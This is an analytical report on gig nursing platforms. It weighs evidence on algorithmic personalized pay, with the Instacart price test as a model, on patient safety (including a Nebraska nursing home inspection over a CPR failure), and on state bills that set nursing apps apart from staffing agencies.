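The example leaves out paid leave and health insurance, which would favor the employee, and tax deductions for driving, which would favor the contractor. It also assumes that the home lets its employee work overtime, which many employers try to avoid.

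### When flexible rates help nurses

Economists typically defend flexible rates by arguing that a flat rate tends to be too low for Christmas Eve and higher than necessary for a quiet Tuesday, so the holiday shift stays empty while several nurses want the Tuesday one. A higher holiday rate compensates a nurse for the inconvenience and ensures patients have care. Mercy's on-demand app already sets its rates this way.

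Wells and colleagues quote an administrator elsewhere who said that without the software, the hospital would probably "blanket a pay increase for whoever picked up a shift". Flexible rates save money by letting the hospital pay extra for only some shifts. The savings come at the expense of nurses who would have shared in the general raise, though those who work the unpopular hours gain.

There is an economic case for personalized pay. Jyotsana Kala (2025) compares it to first-degree price discrimination, in which a seller charges each customer the most they would pay. With wages, an employer pays each worker the least they would accept.

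Suppose three nurses would work for at least $20, $24 and $30 an hour, and each nurse's work is worth $32 an hour to a nursing home. If the home has to pay everyone the same, it does best by hiring two nurses at $24. Hiring the third would leave it with less, because it would have to pay all three $30. If it can pay each nurse her minimum, it hires all three, so more shifts get filled and the third nurse gets work. But the first nurse earns $4 an hour less than she would under equal pay, and the home keeps all the value of the nurses' work above their minimums.

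Filling more shifts is therefore compatible with holding down wages, so a higher fill rate can't settle which is happening. CareRev's claims illustrate the problem, since it advertises both a higher fill rate and a lower hourly rate. Three comparisons would tell more:

- Pay for hard shifts and easy shifts, before and after the software arrives. If night and weekend rates rise while weekday rates fall, pay is following demand. If both fall for comparable work, the software is probably suppressing wages.
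- Rates shown to different nurses for one shift. A demand-based rate should be the same on every phone at the same moment.
- The facility's payment and the nurse's pay. If the nursing home pays the platform the same as before and the nurse gets less, the platform is keeping the difference.

A nurse can escape a low rate by opening another app, unless the hospitals in her city all take their rates from the same software. Wells and colleagues raise the possibility of this "algorithmic collusion" but give no evidence that it has happened in nursing.

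### The Instacart price test

In 2025 Wells led a study of Instacart that compared what different people saw at the same moment. She was then director of research at Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive economic think tank, and worked with colleagues there and at Consumer Reports. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports on five sessions that September, with 437 volunteers.

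In four of the sessions, researchers on a video call guided the volunteers to the same store on Instacart and helped them add the same 18 to 20 products to their carts. Everyone took screenshots of the prices and stopped before paying. Because they shopped simultaneously, ordinary price changes over the day could not explain any differences. For the fifth session, volunteers sat together in a conference room in Washington, D.C., which also ruled out location as an explanation, and the results were much the same.

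The researchers had usable records from 193 people. About 74 percent of the products had more than one price. Among those products, the highest price was on average 13 percent above the lowest, and the widest gap was 23 percent. A dozen eggs at one Washington Safeway had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. The price of a whole basket varied by about 7 percent. Shoppers also fell into groups, and everyone in a group saw the same prices. A Target in Saint Paul had seven such groups.

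The researchers then checked whether age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart explained who paid more, and found no meaningful link. Instacart said it assigned customers to price groups at random and used no personal data in the tests, although brands could use behavioral data for discounts and promotions. The study therefore proved that Instacart showed different prices to different people, but not that it used personal data to set them, and the evidence on nursing has the same gap.

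Groundwork's best-known figure, an extra $1,200 a year for a household of four, is less reliable. It applies the 7 percent spread to a full year's groceries, so it compares a family that was in the most expensive group every week with one that was always in the cheapest. Which price was normal is also unclear. Instacart said most customers saw the standard price, and at a Seattle Safeway 62 percent of the volunteers saw the highest of four prices for a box of crackers, so the lower prices may have been the experimental ones.

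Instacart ended the program 13 days after the video came out on 9 December 2025, according to the Associated Press's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). Wells's evidence for the federal investigation is a Reuters report based on an unnamed source. The California investigation was part of a broader effort on surveillance pricing.

### The same test for nurses

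WFDD (2023) reported that two brothers who drive for Uber sat in one room with their apps open and compared the pay they were offered. Uber showed them nearly identical jobs but offered one brother slightly more, and they could only guess why.

A nursing test could begin the same way, with more people. Researchers would recruit, say, 40 nursing assistants with the same certificate and accounts on the same app, and gather them in one room. At an agreed moment, everyone would open the same nursing home shift and take a screenshot of the rate, the fees and any recommended bid. Nobody would book anything. This is essential on bidding apps, because the winner of a Quick Bid auction can't cancel and because winning bids would differ even if the app treated everyone alike.

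If all 40 screens showed the same rate, the claim about different displayed rates would fail for that app on that day. If the rates differed, the researchers would still need to find out whether the differences were random, as Instacart said its own were.

An experiment could do this better than a survey of the participants' traits. Researchers could randomly assign half of the assistants to accept low-paid shifts for a month and the other half to hold out for higher rates, and reimburse any lost income. They would then have everyone look at the same new shifts. If the app offered less to those who had accepted less, that would be direct evidence of what Dubal describes. With 20 people in each group and offers that typically varied by $2 an hour, the test could reliably detect a gap of about $1.80 but would probably miss one of 50 cents.

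Nurses are harder to recruit than shoppers because anyone can open an Instacart account, while a nursing app accepts only people with the right license or certificate. Some apps also show new shifts sooner to workers with high scores, so some participants might not see a given shift. Nurses have more to lose, too. Wells and Spilda found that ShiftKey's contract lets the company terminate a worker for any reason and bans outside apps and data-scraping tools that give insight into its own app. Taking screenshots by hand may not break that rule, but participants would still be risking their accounts.

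Even a careful test would miss some uses of personal data, because researchers can't randomly assign people credit card debt. A regulator with the power to demand records could look for those uses directly. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that agencies examine a "decision trail" showing which data went into a worker's pay, which rules the software applied, what changed and who approved it. For gig nurses, the records should also include what the facility paid for the shift, which the workers Wells and Spilda interviewed wanted to know but couldn't find out.

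## What the apps mean for patients

Wells argues that gig nursing platforms put patients at risk in several ways. A nurse arrives at an unfamiliar building and nobody shows her around. She doesn't know the residents or how to open their records, and she has no supervisor to ask. She may be working while ill because she has no paid sick leave. The next day, somebody else takes her place. Each of these conditions makes it a little more likely that a patient gets the wrong pill or no help with a meal.

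Wells supports this with her own interviews, a study of two nursing homes and a policy commentary. She doesn't cite others' research on falls, infections and deaths among patients of temporary nurses.

### Evidence for each step

The lack of orientation is the best-documented part of the argument. Wells and Spilda report that most facilities don't require orientation for gig nurses. ShiftKey's own advice supports this. The company tells workers to arrive early enough to get to know the floor, find the supplies and meet the nurse on duty, according to the AI Now Institute, but nobody pays them for that time.

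Several workers in the 2024 interviews also lacked basic information about their patients. Some couldn't get current medication lists or find out who needed help with eating. Shakayla, a Los Angeles nurse who takes ShiftMed shifts on top of a travel nursing job, sometimes couldn't open patient records or find the supply closets. But she also said hospitals in other areas had more money and equipment, so the difference between rich and poor facilities probably explains part of what she noticed.

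Almost every worker complained about supervision. For patients, the most serious complaint came from Aisha, the ShiftKey nursing assistant in Georgia, who said she had no one to tell if she saw mistreatment or abuse. Another worker said she had to be careful not to let her standards slip when nobody was checking.

The limited evidence on working while sick points at least as much to penalties for canceling shifts as to the lack of paid leave. Kristin, the only case in the interviews, had COVID-19 and couldn't work out how to cancel a Clipboard Health shift without losing attendance points. She asked the facility to cancel it, but it refused. The Thomson Reuters Foundation describes an Ohio nurse whom Clipboard Health penalized for alleged infractions that included canceling a shift because of illness. Paid leave would have helped both women, but it wouldn't have removed the penalty for canceling.

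Continuity of care is harder to assess because the interviews don't show how often workers go back to the same place. A ShiftKey nurse said patients "just have all these random folks taking care of them". Wells and Spilda conclude that there is no continuity because facilities usually require no orientation, but a nurse who never had an orientation could still work in the same home every weekend for a year.

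Federal payroll records show that many nursing home staff work at a home only briefly, whether or not an app is involved. *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes* (Petterson, Winter and colleagues, 2026) found that 46 percent of newly hired nursing staff worked fewer than 120 hours in their first 90 days. The government leaves these workers out of the turnover rate it publishes for each home. A nursing assistant who worked ten eight-hour shifts through an app in her first three months would therefore not count, and a home that relied on people like her could look more stable than it was.

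Turnover itself is modestly linked to worse care. When Petterson and colleagues counted everyone, residents of homes with turnover one standard deviation higher (a typical gap between homes) had about 8 percent higher odds of needing more help with daily activities and about 7 percent higher odds of pressure ulcers. Hospital stays were about 2 percent more frequent.

### The inspection at St. Joseph's Villa

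The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, sets standards for nursing homes and publishes inspection reports. CMS's *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2024) concerns the death of a resident at St. Joseph's Villa, a 44-resident home in David City, Nebraska. The resident was severely cognitively impaired and had a signed order to receive CPR if their heart stopped.

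A nursing assistant last saw the resident moving at 12:22 a.m., looked in again before 2:38, and found the resident unresponsive sometime between 5:10 and 5:20. The nurse in charge was a licensed practical nurse working through ShiftKey. The nurse found the resident blue and cold, checked the records, saw the CPR order and called 911 at 5:34. By the nurse's account, the operator said that the sheriff had to investigate before anyone would send an ambulance. The nurse called again, got the same answer and did not start CPR. A deputy arrived at 6:23.

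Inspectors cited the home, not ShiftKey, for failing to follow the resident's wishes and to train agency staff on its CPR policy. They rated the failure "immediate jeopardy", the most serious level. The administrator argued that a cold, blue body showed obvious signs of death, which are a reason not to start CPR under the home's policy.

The inspectors recorded that the nurse who did not start CPR was working through ShiftKey. The administrator said that ShiftKey gives no orientation or training on the home's policies. The inspectors also noted that, in its contract with the home, ShiftKey disclaims any responsibility for, or control over, the work its nurses do.

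The home had an orientation form for agency nurses, but nobody was filling it in because the scheduler responsible had quit. A second agency nurse, whom the inspectors did not link to ShiftKey, had received a full day of orientation, but it did not cover where to find a resident's CPR status or what to do in an emergency.

The AI Now Institute gets some of this wrong. It says staff on duty, who were working for ShiftKey, had not properly administered a CPR checklist. The inspectors identified only one ShiftKey nurse, and the skills checklist that left out CPR belonged to the second agency nurse.

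The inspection is good evidence that a ShiftKey nurse can be in charge of a building at night without knowing its emergency policy, but weaker evidence that this harmed the resident. The nurse found the CPR order, and a physician put the time of death at 5:20, before the first call to 911. A nurse on the home's own staff might also have stopped after hearing what the operator said.

### Fifteen months in two nursing homes

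The closest study of gig nurses at work is *Temp Nurses Go Digital* (2023), by the anthropologist Chia Yu Lien. Lien spent 15 months between 2019 and 2021 in two US nursing homes that used many gig nurses.

Lien found that care suffered, largely through effects on the homes' budgets and permanent staff. Wolbers, van Oostveen and colleagues (2026) summarize how this happened in *Nurse staffing models that rely on employment of temporary nurses*. The homes paid gig nurses premium wages and took in more residents to cover the cost. Staff nurses then had more people to look after, worked more weekends and holidays, and often did extra work without pay. Because gig workers came and went, staff nurses struggled to give residents the personal care they thought essential. Gig nurses had more freedom in how they worked, partly because managers oversaw them less.

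Several gig nurses in the 2024 interviews, however, said that facilities gave them the hardest wings and patients. Dana, the CareRev nurse in St. Louis, said she went home and cried after one such shift. Both accounts can be true, since a gig nurse may get the worst assignment for a day while the permanent staff do the paperwork and work the holidays all year.

Wells and Spilda overstate Lien's study when they write that it found gig nursing led to more catheter use and medical errors. Fieldwork in two nursing homes can't establish rates of either, especially with no comparison to homes that used few gig nurses. Most of the fieldwork also took place during the pandemic, when nursing homes were under unusual strain. The claim about catheters may come from older research on traditional agency staff.

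Lien is also skeptical about regulation as the main remedy. In the dissertation *Uberized Care* (2024), Lien argues that returning workers and residents to the conditions they had before gig work would not be just, and that the health system should redistribute resources to nursing homes instead.

### Falls, infections and deaths

Wolbers and colleagues reviewed 49 studies of temporary nurses and found mixed results. They label only one, Lien's, as a study of gig nurses, and it did not measure patient outcomes. No published study appears to measure patient outcomes for app-based staff separately from other temporary staff.

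There is much more research on temporary nurses as a whole. *Nursing Team Composition and Mortality Following Acute Hospital Admission* (Griffiths, Saville and colleagues, 2024) matched the records of 626,313 admissions at four English hospital groups to the staff on each ward each day. *Increased Utilization of Overtime and Agency Nurses and Patient Safety* (Pittman, Tiunn and colleagues, 2025) compared agency hours with ten safety measures at 70 US hospitals from 2019 to 2022. *Agency nurses linked to lower CMS ratings* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes a study of nursing homes' federal five-star ratings from 2017 to 2022.

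| Outcome | Result where temporary nurses did more of the work | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Risk 2.3% higher for each extra 10 percentage points of temporary registered nurses | Griffiths and colleagues |
| Deaths | No link in a US study, once researchers accounted for hospitals' working conditions | Wolbers and colleagues |
| Falls | More reported falls on hospital units where temporary nurses worked at least 15% of registered nurse hours | Wolbers and colleagues |
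| Falls causing hip fractures | No clear link | Pittman and colleagues |
| Infections | No clear link in a study of intensive care units | Wolbers and colleagues |
| Pressure ulcers | Risk 0.79% higher for each 10% increase in agency hours | Pittman and colleagues |
| Inspection citations | Worse records in nursing homes with more contract nurses | Wolbers and colleagues |
| Nursing home stars | Odds of a higher rating 4% to 5% lower for each 10% increase in agency staff | Becker's Hospital Review |

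Most of these effects are small. About 51 of every 1,000 patients in the English study died within 30 days of admission. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of temporary registered nurses would raise that to about 52.

Some of the results are also fragile. Pittman and colleagues tested ten outcomes and found links with two, pressure ulcers and bleeding around surgery. Testing that many makes a chance finding more likely, and neither link would pass the strictest correction for this. Star ratings are a poor measure of care here because they partly reflect staffing, so a nursing home can lose stars for having too few nurses even if its residents do well.

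Results can also change from year to year. *Pediatric Intensive Care Nurse Staffing Measures and Patient Outcomes* covered 218,789 admissions of children. For 2019, the researchers found no link between staffing and the outcomes they studied, but in 2020 a higher share of agency nurses was associated with more pneumonia among children on ventilators.

The findings on nursing homes are more consistent, and they matter more here because many app shifts are there. *Use of agency staff in nursing homes* (2009), based on 3,876 homes, found that lower use of agency staff, whether aides or registered nurses, was strongly associated with better quality. *Nurse Aide Agency Staffing and Quality of Care in Nursing Homes* (2008) found that homes with more agency aides generally had lower quality. According to a review by Wolbers and colleagues, homes with many agency aides use restraints and catheters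 more and have more pressure ulcers and poorer pain control. There are exceptions, including a study in the review that linked extra agency registered nurses to better care.

App-based nurses could be riskier than these averages suggest, because the averages include temporary nurses on much longer assignments. One hospital study in the review found no link between temporary nurses and harm, but those nurses had three-month contracts, experience in similar hospitals and three days of orientation on their unit. A nurse who books one Saturday shift through an app isn't guaranteed any of these.

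### Facilities that are already short of staff

A nursing home with plenty of permanent staff has little reason to pay for an app or an agency. Homes that do pay are often short of nurses, and a shortage can itself cause falls and pressure ulcers. If researchers simply compare homes that use temporary nurses with homes that don't, they may blame the temporary nurses for harm caused by the shortage.

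One nursing home administrator described this pattern in *Examination of Staffing Shortages at US Nursing Homes During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, saying the home used agency workers "to be able to keep the building staffed according to the guidelines". A CareRev nurse told Wells and Spilda that hospitals use the apps out of desperation. The table's US study of deaths fits this explanation, since the apparent harm disappeared when researchers accounted for poor working conditions.

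Griffiths and colleagues partly avoid the problem. Their method allows for lasting differences between wards, so it largely compares better-staffed days with worse-staffed days on the same ward. They also adjusted for how likely each patient was to die. Temporary nurses were still associated with slightly more deaths, whether or not the ward was short-staffed that day. The method can't rule out that wards call in temporary nurses on days that are unusually difficult for other reasons.

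Adjusting for shortages can also hide real harm. *Agency Nursing Staff Utilization and Turnover in Nursing Homes* found that homes using more agency staff may have higher turnover, especially among registered nurses. Homes that lose staff hire temporary nurses, but Lien's fieldwork suggests that temporary nurses can also drive staff away. If so, using temporary nurses causes part of the shortage, and a study that adjusts for the shortage also removes some of the effect of using them.

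### An unfamiliar nurse or an empty shift

When a nurse calls in sick at five in the morning, the manager often has to choose between bringing in a stranger and leaving the shift unfilled. The evidence favors bringing in the stranger. Griffiths and colleagues found that each day a patient spent on a ward with fewer registered nurses than usual raised the risk of death by 7.9 percent, or about 4 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. They then estimated how much of that risk a ward could avoid by filling the gap.

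| Who fills the gap | Estimated change in the risk of death |
|---|---|
| Permanent registered nurses | −7.7% |
| Temporary registered nurses | −4.1% |
| Temporary assistants from the hospital's own pool | −4.1% |
| Assistants from an outside agency | −1.2% |

A temporary registered nurse provides a little more than half the benefit of a permanent one, while an agency assistant provides very little. That is a concern with gig platforms, which send out many nursing assistants. The estimates assume that staffing caused the differences in deaths. They also come from English hospital wards, where patients are sicker than most nursing home residents and assistants do different work.

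The size of the staffing shortage also matters. In another British study in the review by Wolbers and colleagues, nurses left more care undone on shifts with more agency nurses when the shift was fully staffed or slightly short, but not when it was short by a quarter or more. Permanent staff have to spend time showing a newcomer around, which is worth it when the ward is badly short of nurses.

Suppose a nursing home has four assistants for 40 residents and one calls in sick. The other three would have about 13 residents each instead of 10. Bringing in a replacement through an app returns the number to 10. Even if each of the three spends half an hour helping the replacement, the home loses an hour and a half of work and gains most of an eight-hour shift.

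Sending a sick nurse home can also harm patients if nobody can replace her, and shortages are common. *Modeling Nursing Home Harms From COVID-19 Staff Furlough Policies* reports that in 2017 and 2018, 91 percent of US nursing homes were short of registered nurses more than 40 percent of the time. During the pandemic, shortages affected feeding, bathing and medication, and residents developed bedsores, became dehydrated and lost weight.

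The case for temporary staff is weaker when a home uses them every day. According to *Nursing Homes Increasingly Rely On Staffing Agencies For Direct Care Nursing*, almost half of US nursing homes used agency staff in 2022, up from 23 percent in 2018, and 13.8 percent used them every day. Agency staff cost 50 to 60 percent more per hour than a home's own employees, so the same money would buy more hours from permanent staff, if the home could recruit them. For homes that use agency staff every day, the alternative to a temporary nurse may be better pay for permanent ones.

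### License checks and return visits

The platforms respond to safety concerns mainly by pointing to their checks of workers' credentials and backgrounds. These checks protect patients from people who shouldn't be nursing, a real danger in a business that hires without interviews. But a nurse can pass them without knowing which residents choke on solid food. The inspectors at St. Joseph's Villa reported no problem with the ShiftKey nurse's license.

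The checks also rely partly on workers to report themselves. Wells and Spilda found that ShiftKey's contract requires nurses to tell the company if a licensing board or hospital disciplines them. A nurse who has just lost her license has a reason not to report it, so patients depend on how often the company checks again.

A short orientation would address more of Wells's concerns. CMS reports that after the death in Nebraska, the home began teaching every agency nurse its CPR procedure before the nurse's next shift. The home also put lists of residents' CPR choices on the medication carts and the emergency cart. Measures like these take less than three days and would help any newcomer, including a nurse the platform employs.

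Sending the same nurses back to a home would help with continuity. A nurse on her tenth shift there knows the residents and where the supplies are, even if she booked all ten through an app. Wolbers and colleagues cite emergency department research which found that permanent staff trusted temporary colleagues who came back often. The apps could encourage return visits by offering shifts first to nurses who have worked in the building before. None of the large platforms appears to have published how many of its shifts go to returning nurses, although they could work it out from their clock-in records.

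## State bills that set nursing apps apart from staffing agencies

Many states regulate the firms that supply temporary nurses. During the pandemic, critics accused healthcare staffing agencies of price gouging and of sending out workers they hadn't vetted, and states including Colorado, Minnesota and New York passed tighter laws. According to the AI Now Institute, most of these laws make agencies register every year, name their owners, certify workers' credentials, and report the average wage they pay and the rate they charge facilities. A state could use the last two figures to see how much of a facility's payment reaches the nurse. Wells told Congress that gig nursing platforms, which supply many of the same facilities, want states to treat them as a different kind of business.

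### Seventeen states, or fewer

Wells's figure of seventeen states comes from the April 2026 report on lobbying that she wrote with Pinto and Spilda. Its appendix lists measures since 2022, with a short description of each, its status, its sponsors' party, and any platforms that lobbied. The entries cite public records. But the report doesn't explain how its authors searched for bills or decided which to include, so a state's absence could mean it had no bill or they didn't find one.

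Wells told Congress that lawmakers had introduced bills in all seventeen states, which is slightly wrong. California's measure was a proposed ballot initiative, and Louisiana's is a set of health department rules. Tennessee's 2023 law defines platforms as staffing agencies, although it lets them use contractors. That leaves fourteen states where legislators have tried to treat platforms as a separate kind of business.

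The AI Now Institute lists 24 measures in the seventeen states, because some states had several.

| Status in April 2026 | Number | Where |
|---|---|---|
| In effect | 5 | Colorado, Iowa, Missouri (a rule), Tennessee, Utah |
| Pending | 10 | Georgia, Illinois, Kansas, Louisiana (a rule), Minnesota, Nebraska, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Utah (a rule) |
| Dead | 7 | Iowa, Minnesota, Missouri, Nebraska, Nevada, Ohio, Wisconsin |
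| Withdrawn | 2 | California (a ballot measure), Iowa |

Most of the pending bills have since expired. The legislatures of Georgia, Kansas, Minnesota, Nebraska and Rhode Island have finished their regular sessions, and Pennsylvania's ended on 30 November. In 2027, sponsors in those states would have to reintroduce any bill that had not passed. The sessions in Illinois and Ohio have a few weeks left.

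The AI Now Institute also counts "an additional eight states" whose older laws exempt, or may exempt, platforms from some employment rules: Alabama, Arizona, Indiana, Iowa, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee and West Virginia. Iowa, Louisiana and Tennessee are also among the seventeen, so the total is 22 states, or "nearly half" of the country, as the executive summary puts it.

The older laws are poor evidence of lobbying by nursing companies, because none of them is specifically about nursing. The West Virginia and Louisiana laws apply to businesses of any kind, and the other six apply to digital platforms in every industry. The older laws may still matter more to nurses than the newer bills, because they are already in force. Arizona's 2016 law, for example, covers wages, sick pay, unemployment insurance and workers' compensation.

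### Exemptions from employment law and from agency rules

The AI Now Institute sorts the bills into two types.

| | Exempt from worker-protection law | Exempt from agency rules |
|---|---|---|
| What a platform avoids | Duties such as paying overtime or contributing to unemployment insurance | Duties such as reporting wages and charges to the state |
| States | California, Georgia, Missouri, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Wisconsin | Colorado, Illinois, Iowa, Louisiana, Minnesota, Missouri, Nevada, Rhode Island |
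| In effect by April 2026 | None | Colorado, Iowa, Missouri |

The first type of bill would harm workers more. As of early December 2026, no state appears to have enacted a version written for nursing platforms. Pennsylvania's bill, which had a Democratic sponsor, would have exempted platform workers who work under 32 hours a week from all of the state's employment laws.

The second type mostly affects what the state knows about a company. Iowa's 2024 law, for example, exempts platforms from reporting their rates and wages for positions that Medicare or Medicaid funds. But an exemption from agency rules can also deny workers legal protections. Illinois protects agency nurses from being fired without just cause and gives many temporary workers a right to the same pay and benefits as permanent staff. The Illinois bill would exempt platforms from both laws.

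Four of the seventeen states fit neither type. Tennessee regulates platforms as agencies. Utah's law and the bills in Kansas and Nebraska set rules for platforms while describing their workers as independent contractors. The Kansas bill would have required platforms to provide workers' compensation and let the state survey workers without notice, so it's hard to call it deregulation.

### What a new category does

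Normally, a company's legal duties depend on what it does. A company that sends temporary nurses to hospitals is probably a staffing agency, and a nurse who meets the legal test for an employee is an employee. A new category such as "health care worker platform" lets a legislature attach different duties to the same activity.

Ohio's Senate Bill 423 defines a health care worker platform as anyone who operates an electronic system through which health care workers can accept shifts at a facility, according to the state legislature's official summary, *S.B. 423 Bill Analysis* (Luzzi, 2026). A worker who books a shift this way would not be an employee under several state laws if the platform met a list of conditions. Because the definition depends on the use of software, a traditional staffing agency that let its nurses book shifts through an app could probably qualify too.

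Many bills about agency rules define a platform as a company that hires its workers as independent contractors. In Colorado, a company that books shifts through an app and employs its nurses therefore has to follow the agency rules, while a rival that uses contractors does not. This gives platforms a reason to avoid hiring employees.

The AI Now Institute worries that courts and regulators will borrow these definitions when deciding whether a nurse is an employee. That could happen, but such definitions usually apply only to the law that contains them, and the institute cites no case in which a court has extended one. The wording could even hurt a platform. If a court found that its nurses were employees, the state could argue that the company no longer fits the definition and must meet every requirement for staffing agencies.

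Uber made this method famous by persuading dozens of states that it was not a transportation company. The states created a new legal category, the "transportation network company," for Uber and its rivals. The AI Now Institute argues that this label let ride-hailing companies avoid responsibility for passenger safety, minimum wages and social insurance. The ride-hailing laws also commonly required background checks and insurance, much as some of the nursing bills do.

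The similarity to earlier gig-work laws is clearest in Georgia. WorkCompCentral's *Bill Would Exempt 'Gig' Nurses From Comp* (2026) compares the state's nursing bill to a 2022 law that classified people who work for Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and similar companies as contractors. California's proposed ballot measure on nursing came two years after Uber and other companies won a ballot campaign there to keep app drivers as contractors.

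Nursing platforms have less political power than Uber, which could ask its passengers to write to their representatives. The platforms' customers are hospitals and nursing homes, and the AI Now Institute notes that the companies have not texted workers or facility administrators about their campaigns.

### Colorado and Utah

Colorado's Senate Bill 22-210 created the state's rules for staffing agencies in 2022 and exempted platforms that use contractors from all of them. The AI Now Institute thinks this exemption from agency rules is probably the broadest of any state's. It does not cover wage law, so a Colorado nurse can still argue that she is an employee and claim overtime.

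Companies have cited Colorado as a precedent in other states. Kare Technologies asked Kansas legislators to "recognize the labor model" it uses, citing Colorado's definition and Missouri's rules. The appendix lists platform lobbying on the Colorado bill as unknown.

Utah's Senate Bill 228, from 2025, requires platforms to register and meet operating requirements, and defines them as engaging workers as independent contractors. It does not require the reports on wages and charges that many other states do. A state senator praised the bill as "lightest-touch regulation", and the general counsel of Nursa, a platform that lobbied on it, agreed. The general counsel spoke for a "Healthcare Marketplace Coalition", which the AI Now Institute says does not yet appear to exist.

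Utah had no nursing agency rules to exempt platforms from, so its law added regulation. The law still helps the platforms because it gives them official recognition and a contractor definition, and places little burden on them.

In February 2026, Utah's licensing division proposed enforcing the law through informal proceedings, which have looser rules of evidence and don't let the parties demand documents from each other. The AI Now Institute says this would undermine the law. The proposal could make a case against a platform harder to prove, since the company holds most of the records, but informal proceedings can be quicker and cheaper for a regulator.

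### Georgia's House Bill 991

As legislators introduced it in January 2026, Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 991* would have exempted platforms from both unemployment insurance and workers' compensation. To qualify, a company needed a written contract with the worker, and had to comply with it. The contract had to promise that the company would not do any of seven things, including:

- set the dates, times or minimum hours when the worker must be available;
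- end the contract because the worker turned down a shift;
- stop the worker from using other platforms, except during a shift;
- control the "means and methods" of the work;
- charge a fee if a facility hires the worker permanently.

Some of these promises have real value. For example, a nursing assistant can take a job at a home she likes without the home having to pay the platform for hiring her. But the list doesn't address who sets the pay, how the app rates workers or what happens to a worker who cancels. It also covers only the platform's control over the work, although the nursing home directs the assistant's care of its residents.

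The House Industry and Labor Committee narrowed the bill within two weeks. The Georgia General Assembly's *Substitute to HB 991* drops the exemption from workers' compensation and keeps only the one from unemployment insurance. The AI Now Institute still listed both exemptions in April.

The committee's substitute removed the exemption, but it also removed a protection for workers, the original bill's requirement that platforms carry occupational accident insurance. This private insurance can pay medical costs and lost wages after an injury at work. Without the exemption, an injured worker could seek workers' compensation under the ordinary test, but if she were found to be a contractor, the bill would not guarantee her any accident coverage.

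The Georgia House of Representatives' *2026 Composite Status* (2026) shows that the committee approved the substitute on 29 January. The full House had still not voted on it by 12 March, after finishing with most of its own bills. The session ended soon afterward, so the bill was almost certainly dead by the time Wells testified.

### Ohio's two bills

Ohio has come closest to exempting nursing platforms from employment law. Its 2025 House Bill 277 covers the state's minimum wage and overtime rules, its law on paying wages on time, workers' compensation, unemployment insurance and income tax (Luzzi, 2025, *H.B. 277 Bill Analysis*). ShiftKey and Clipboard Health lobbied on the bill. It was still in a House committee in April 2026 (Ohio House, *House Bill 277*).

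Senator Susan Manchester, a Republican, introduced Senate Bill 423 on 14 April 2026. It covers the same laws, but the AI Now report was nearly finished by then, so the bill came too late for it. The Senate passed the bill on 10 June, the day after Wells testified, according to FastDemocracy's *Regards employment status of health care workers for certain laws*, although the Senate's announcement is dated 11 June.

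The bill sets fourteen conditions for treating a worker as a contractor. They replace Ohio's separate tests for wages, tax, unemployment insurance and workers' compensation. Luzzi describes the bill as Manchester introduced it, before the Senate Health Committee amended it.

| Question | Under Ohio's ordinary tests | Under S.B. 423 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the pay? | A company that sets it looks more like an employer | The platform or facility may set it, as long as the worker agrees |
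| Who directs the work? | Direction by the platform or the facility can make that company an employer | Only the platform's direction counts, although the bill also frees the facility |
| Can the worker turn down shifts? | This is one factor among several | The platform can't penalize her for refusing one |
| Does the worker really run a business? | This is central for minimum wage and overtime | The conditions don't ask |
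| What does the contract say? | It helps but doesn't settle the matter | It must say she is a contractor |

The bill's most important feature is that the nursing home would not count as an assistant's employer, even if a supervisor there controlled her work in the ordinary sense by telling her which residents to bathe, when to take her break and how to write up her notes. The platform would not count as her employer either.

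Some conditions would benefit workers. A platform can't impose a noncompete agreement, charge a fee when a facility hires someone, or require a minimum number of shifts. It must carry occupational accident insurance and liability insurance, or check that the worker has them. If the platform only checks, the worker could end up paying for both policies.

The bill also has an exception meant to stop facilities from turning their own staff into contractors. The bill doesn't apply to someone who has a job at the facility and has earned wages there in the previous 14 days, or who is on approved leave. But the exception requires an existing job, so a nursing home could apparently dismiss an assistant and then bring her back through an app as a contractor.

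Federal law would limit the bill's effect. A nursing assistant in Ohio could still claim overtime under the Fair Labor Standards Act. Ohio's constitution also sets the state minimum wage and uses the federal definition of an employee, so the legislature may not be able to take that wage away with an ordinary law. Workers would lose most on unemployment insurance and workers' compensation, where state law decides who is covered.

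Manchester argued that facilities have few ways to find independent professionals to fill staffing gaps. In the Ohio Senate's *Senate Passes Manchester Bill Addressing Staffing Shortages for Healthcare Facilities* (2026), she says the bill offers "flexibility and clarity" to both facilities and workers. Clarity is a reasonable aim when one state uses several different tests, but a clear rule could also have made the workers employees, so clarity alone is not an argument for contractor status.

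The Senate passed the bill unanimously, and two Democrats cosponsored it. Ohio House's *Senate Bill 423* lists two licensed practical nurses and representatives of ShiftKey and Clipboard Health as witnesses in favor, and nobody against. The Ohio Nurses Association, a union and professional body, testified as an "interested party".

The Ohio Nurses Association was more critical two weeks after the vote. Its *ONA Sets the Record Straight on Senate Bill 423* (2026) says the staffing crisis comes from working conditions, not from a lack of platforms or contractor jobs. This is a fair reply to Manchester's claim about shortages, but it doesn't address whether app nurses should be contractors.

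The bill went to the House Commerce and Labor Committee. According to the Ohio House, the committee had not approved it or listed a hearing on it by late November. Ohio's two-year legislative term is almost over. *Nurse staffing fixes have gone nowhere in the Ohio legislature* (Donaldson, 2026) explains that bills die if they don't reach the governor in December.

### Wisconsin's failed bill

Wisconsin's Assembly Bill 794 and its companion, Senate Bill 768, would have exempted platforms that use contractors from all of the state's employment laws. Van Wanggaard and Rick Gundrum, the Republicans who spoke for the legislation, said platforms were different from staffing agencies. At a meeting of the state's unemployment insurance council in February 2026, a union representative asked Gundrum whether platforms follow the same model as an agency. Gundrum answered, "Correct," according to the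 AI Now Institute, which had an author at the meeting.

The bill drew a wider range of critics than Ohio's did. Stephanie Bloomingdale of the Wisconsin AFL-CIO, the state's labor federation, said that out-of-state companies did not want to follow basic employment laws, and feared that hospitals would use the apps to replace unionized staff. Several insurance groups also registered against the bill, possibly for commercial reasons, since employers that no longer need workers' compensation insurance stop buying it.

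More surprising criticism came from the platforms' own market. A lobbyist for more than 500 long-term care facilities told senators that homes struggle to make sure platform workers are "appropriately trained" and that poor work by app staff had led to "significant regulatory enforcement incidents". Nursing homes have a lot to gain from a law under which they don't employ the people who work there, so their complaints deserve some weight.

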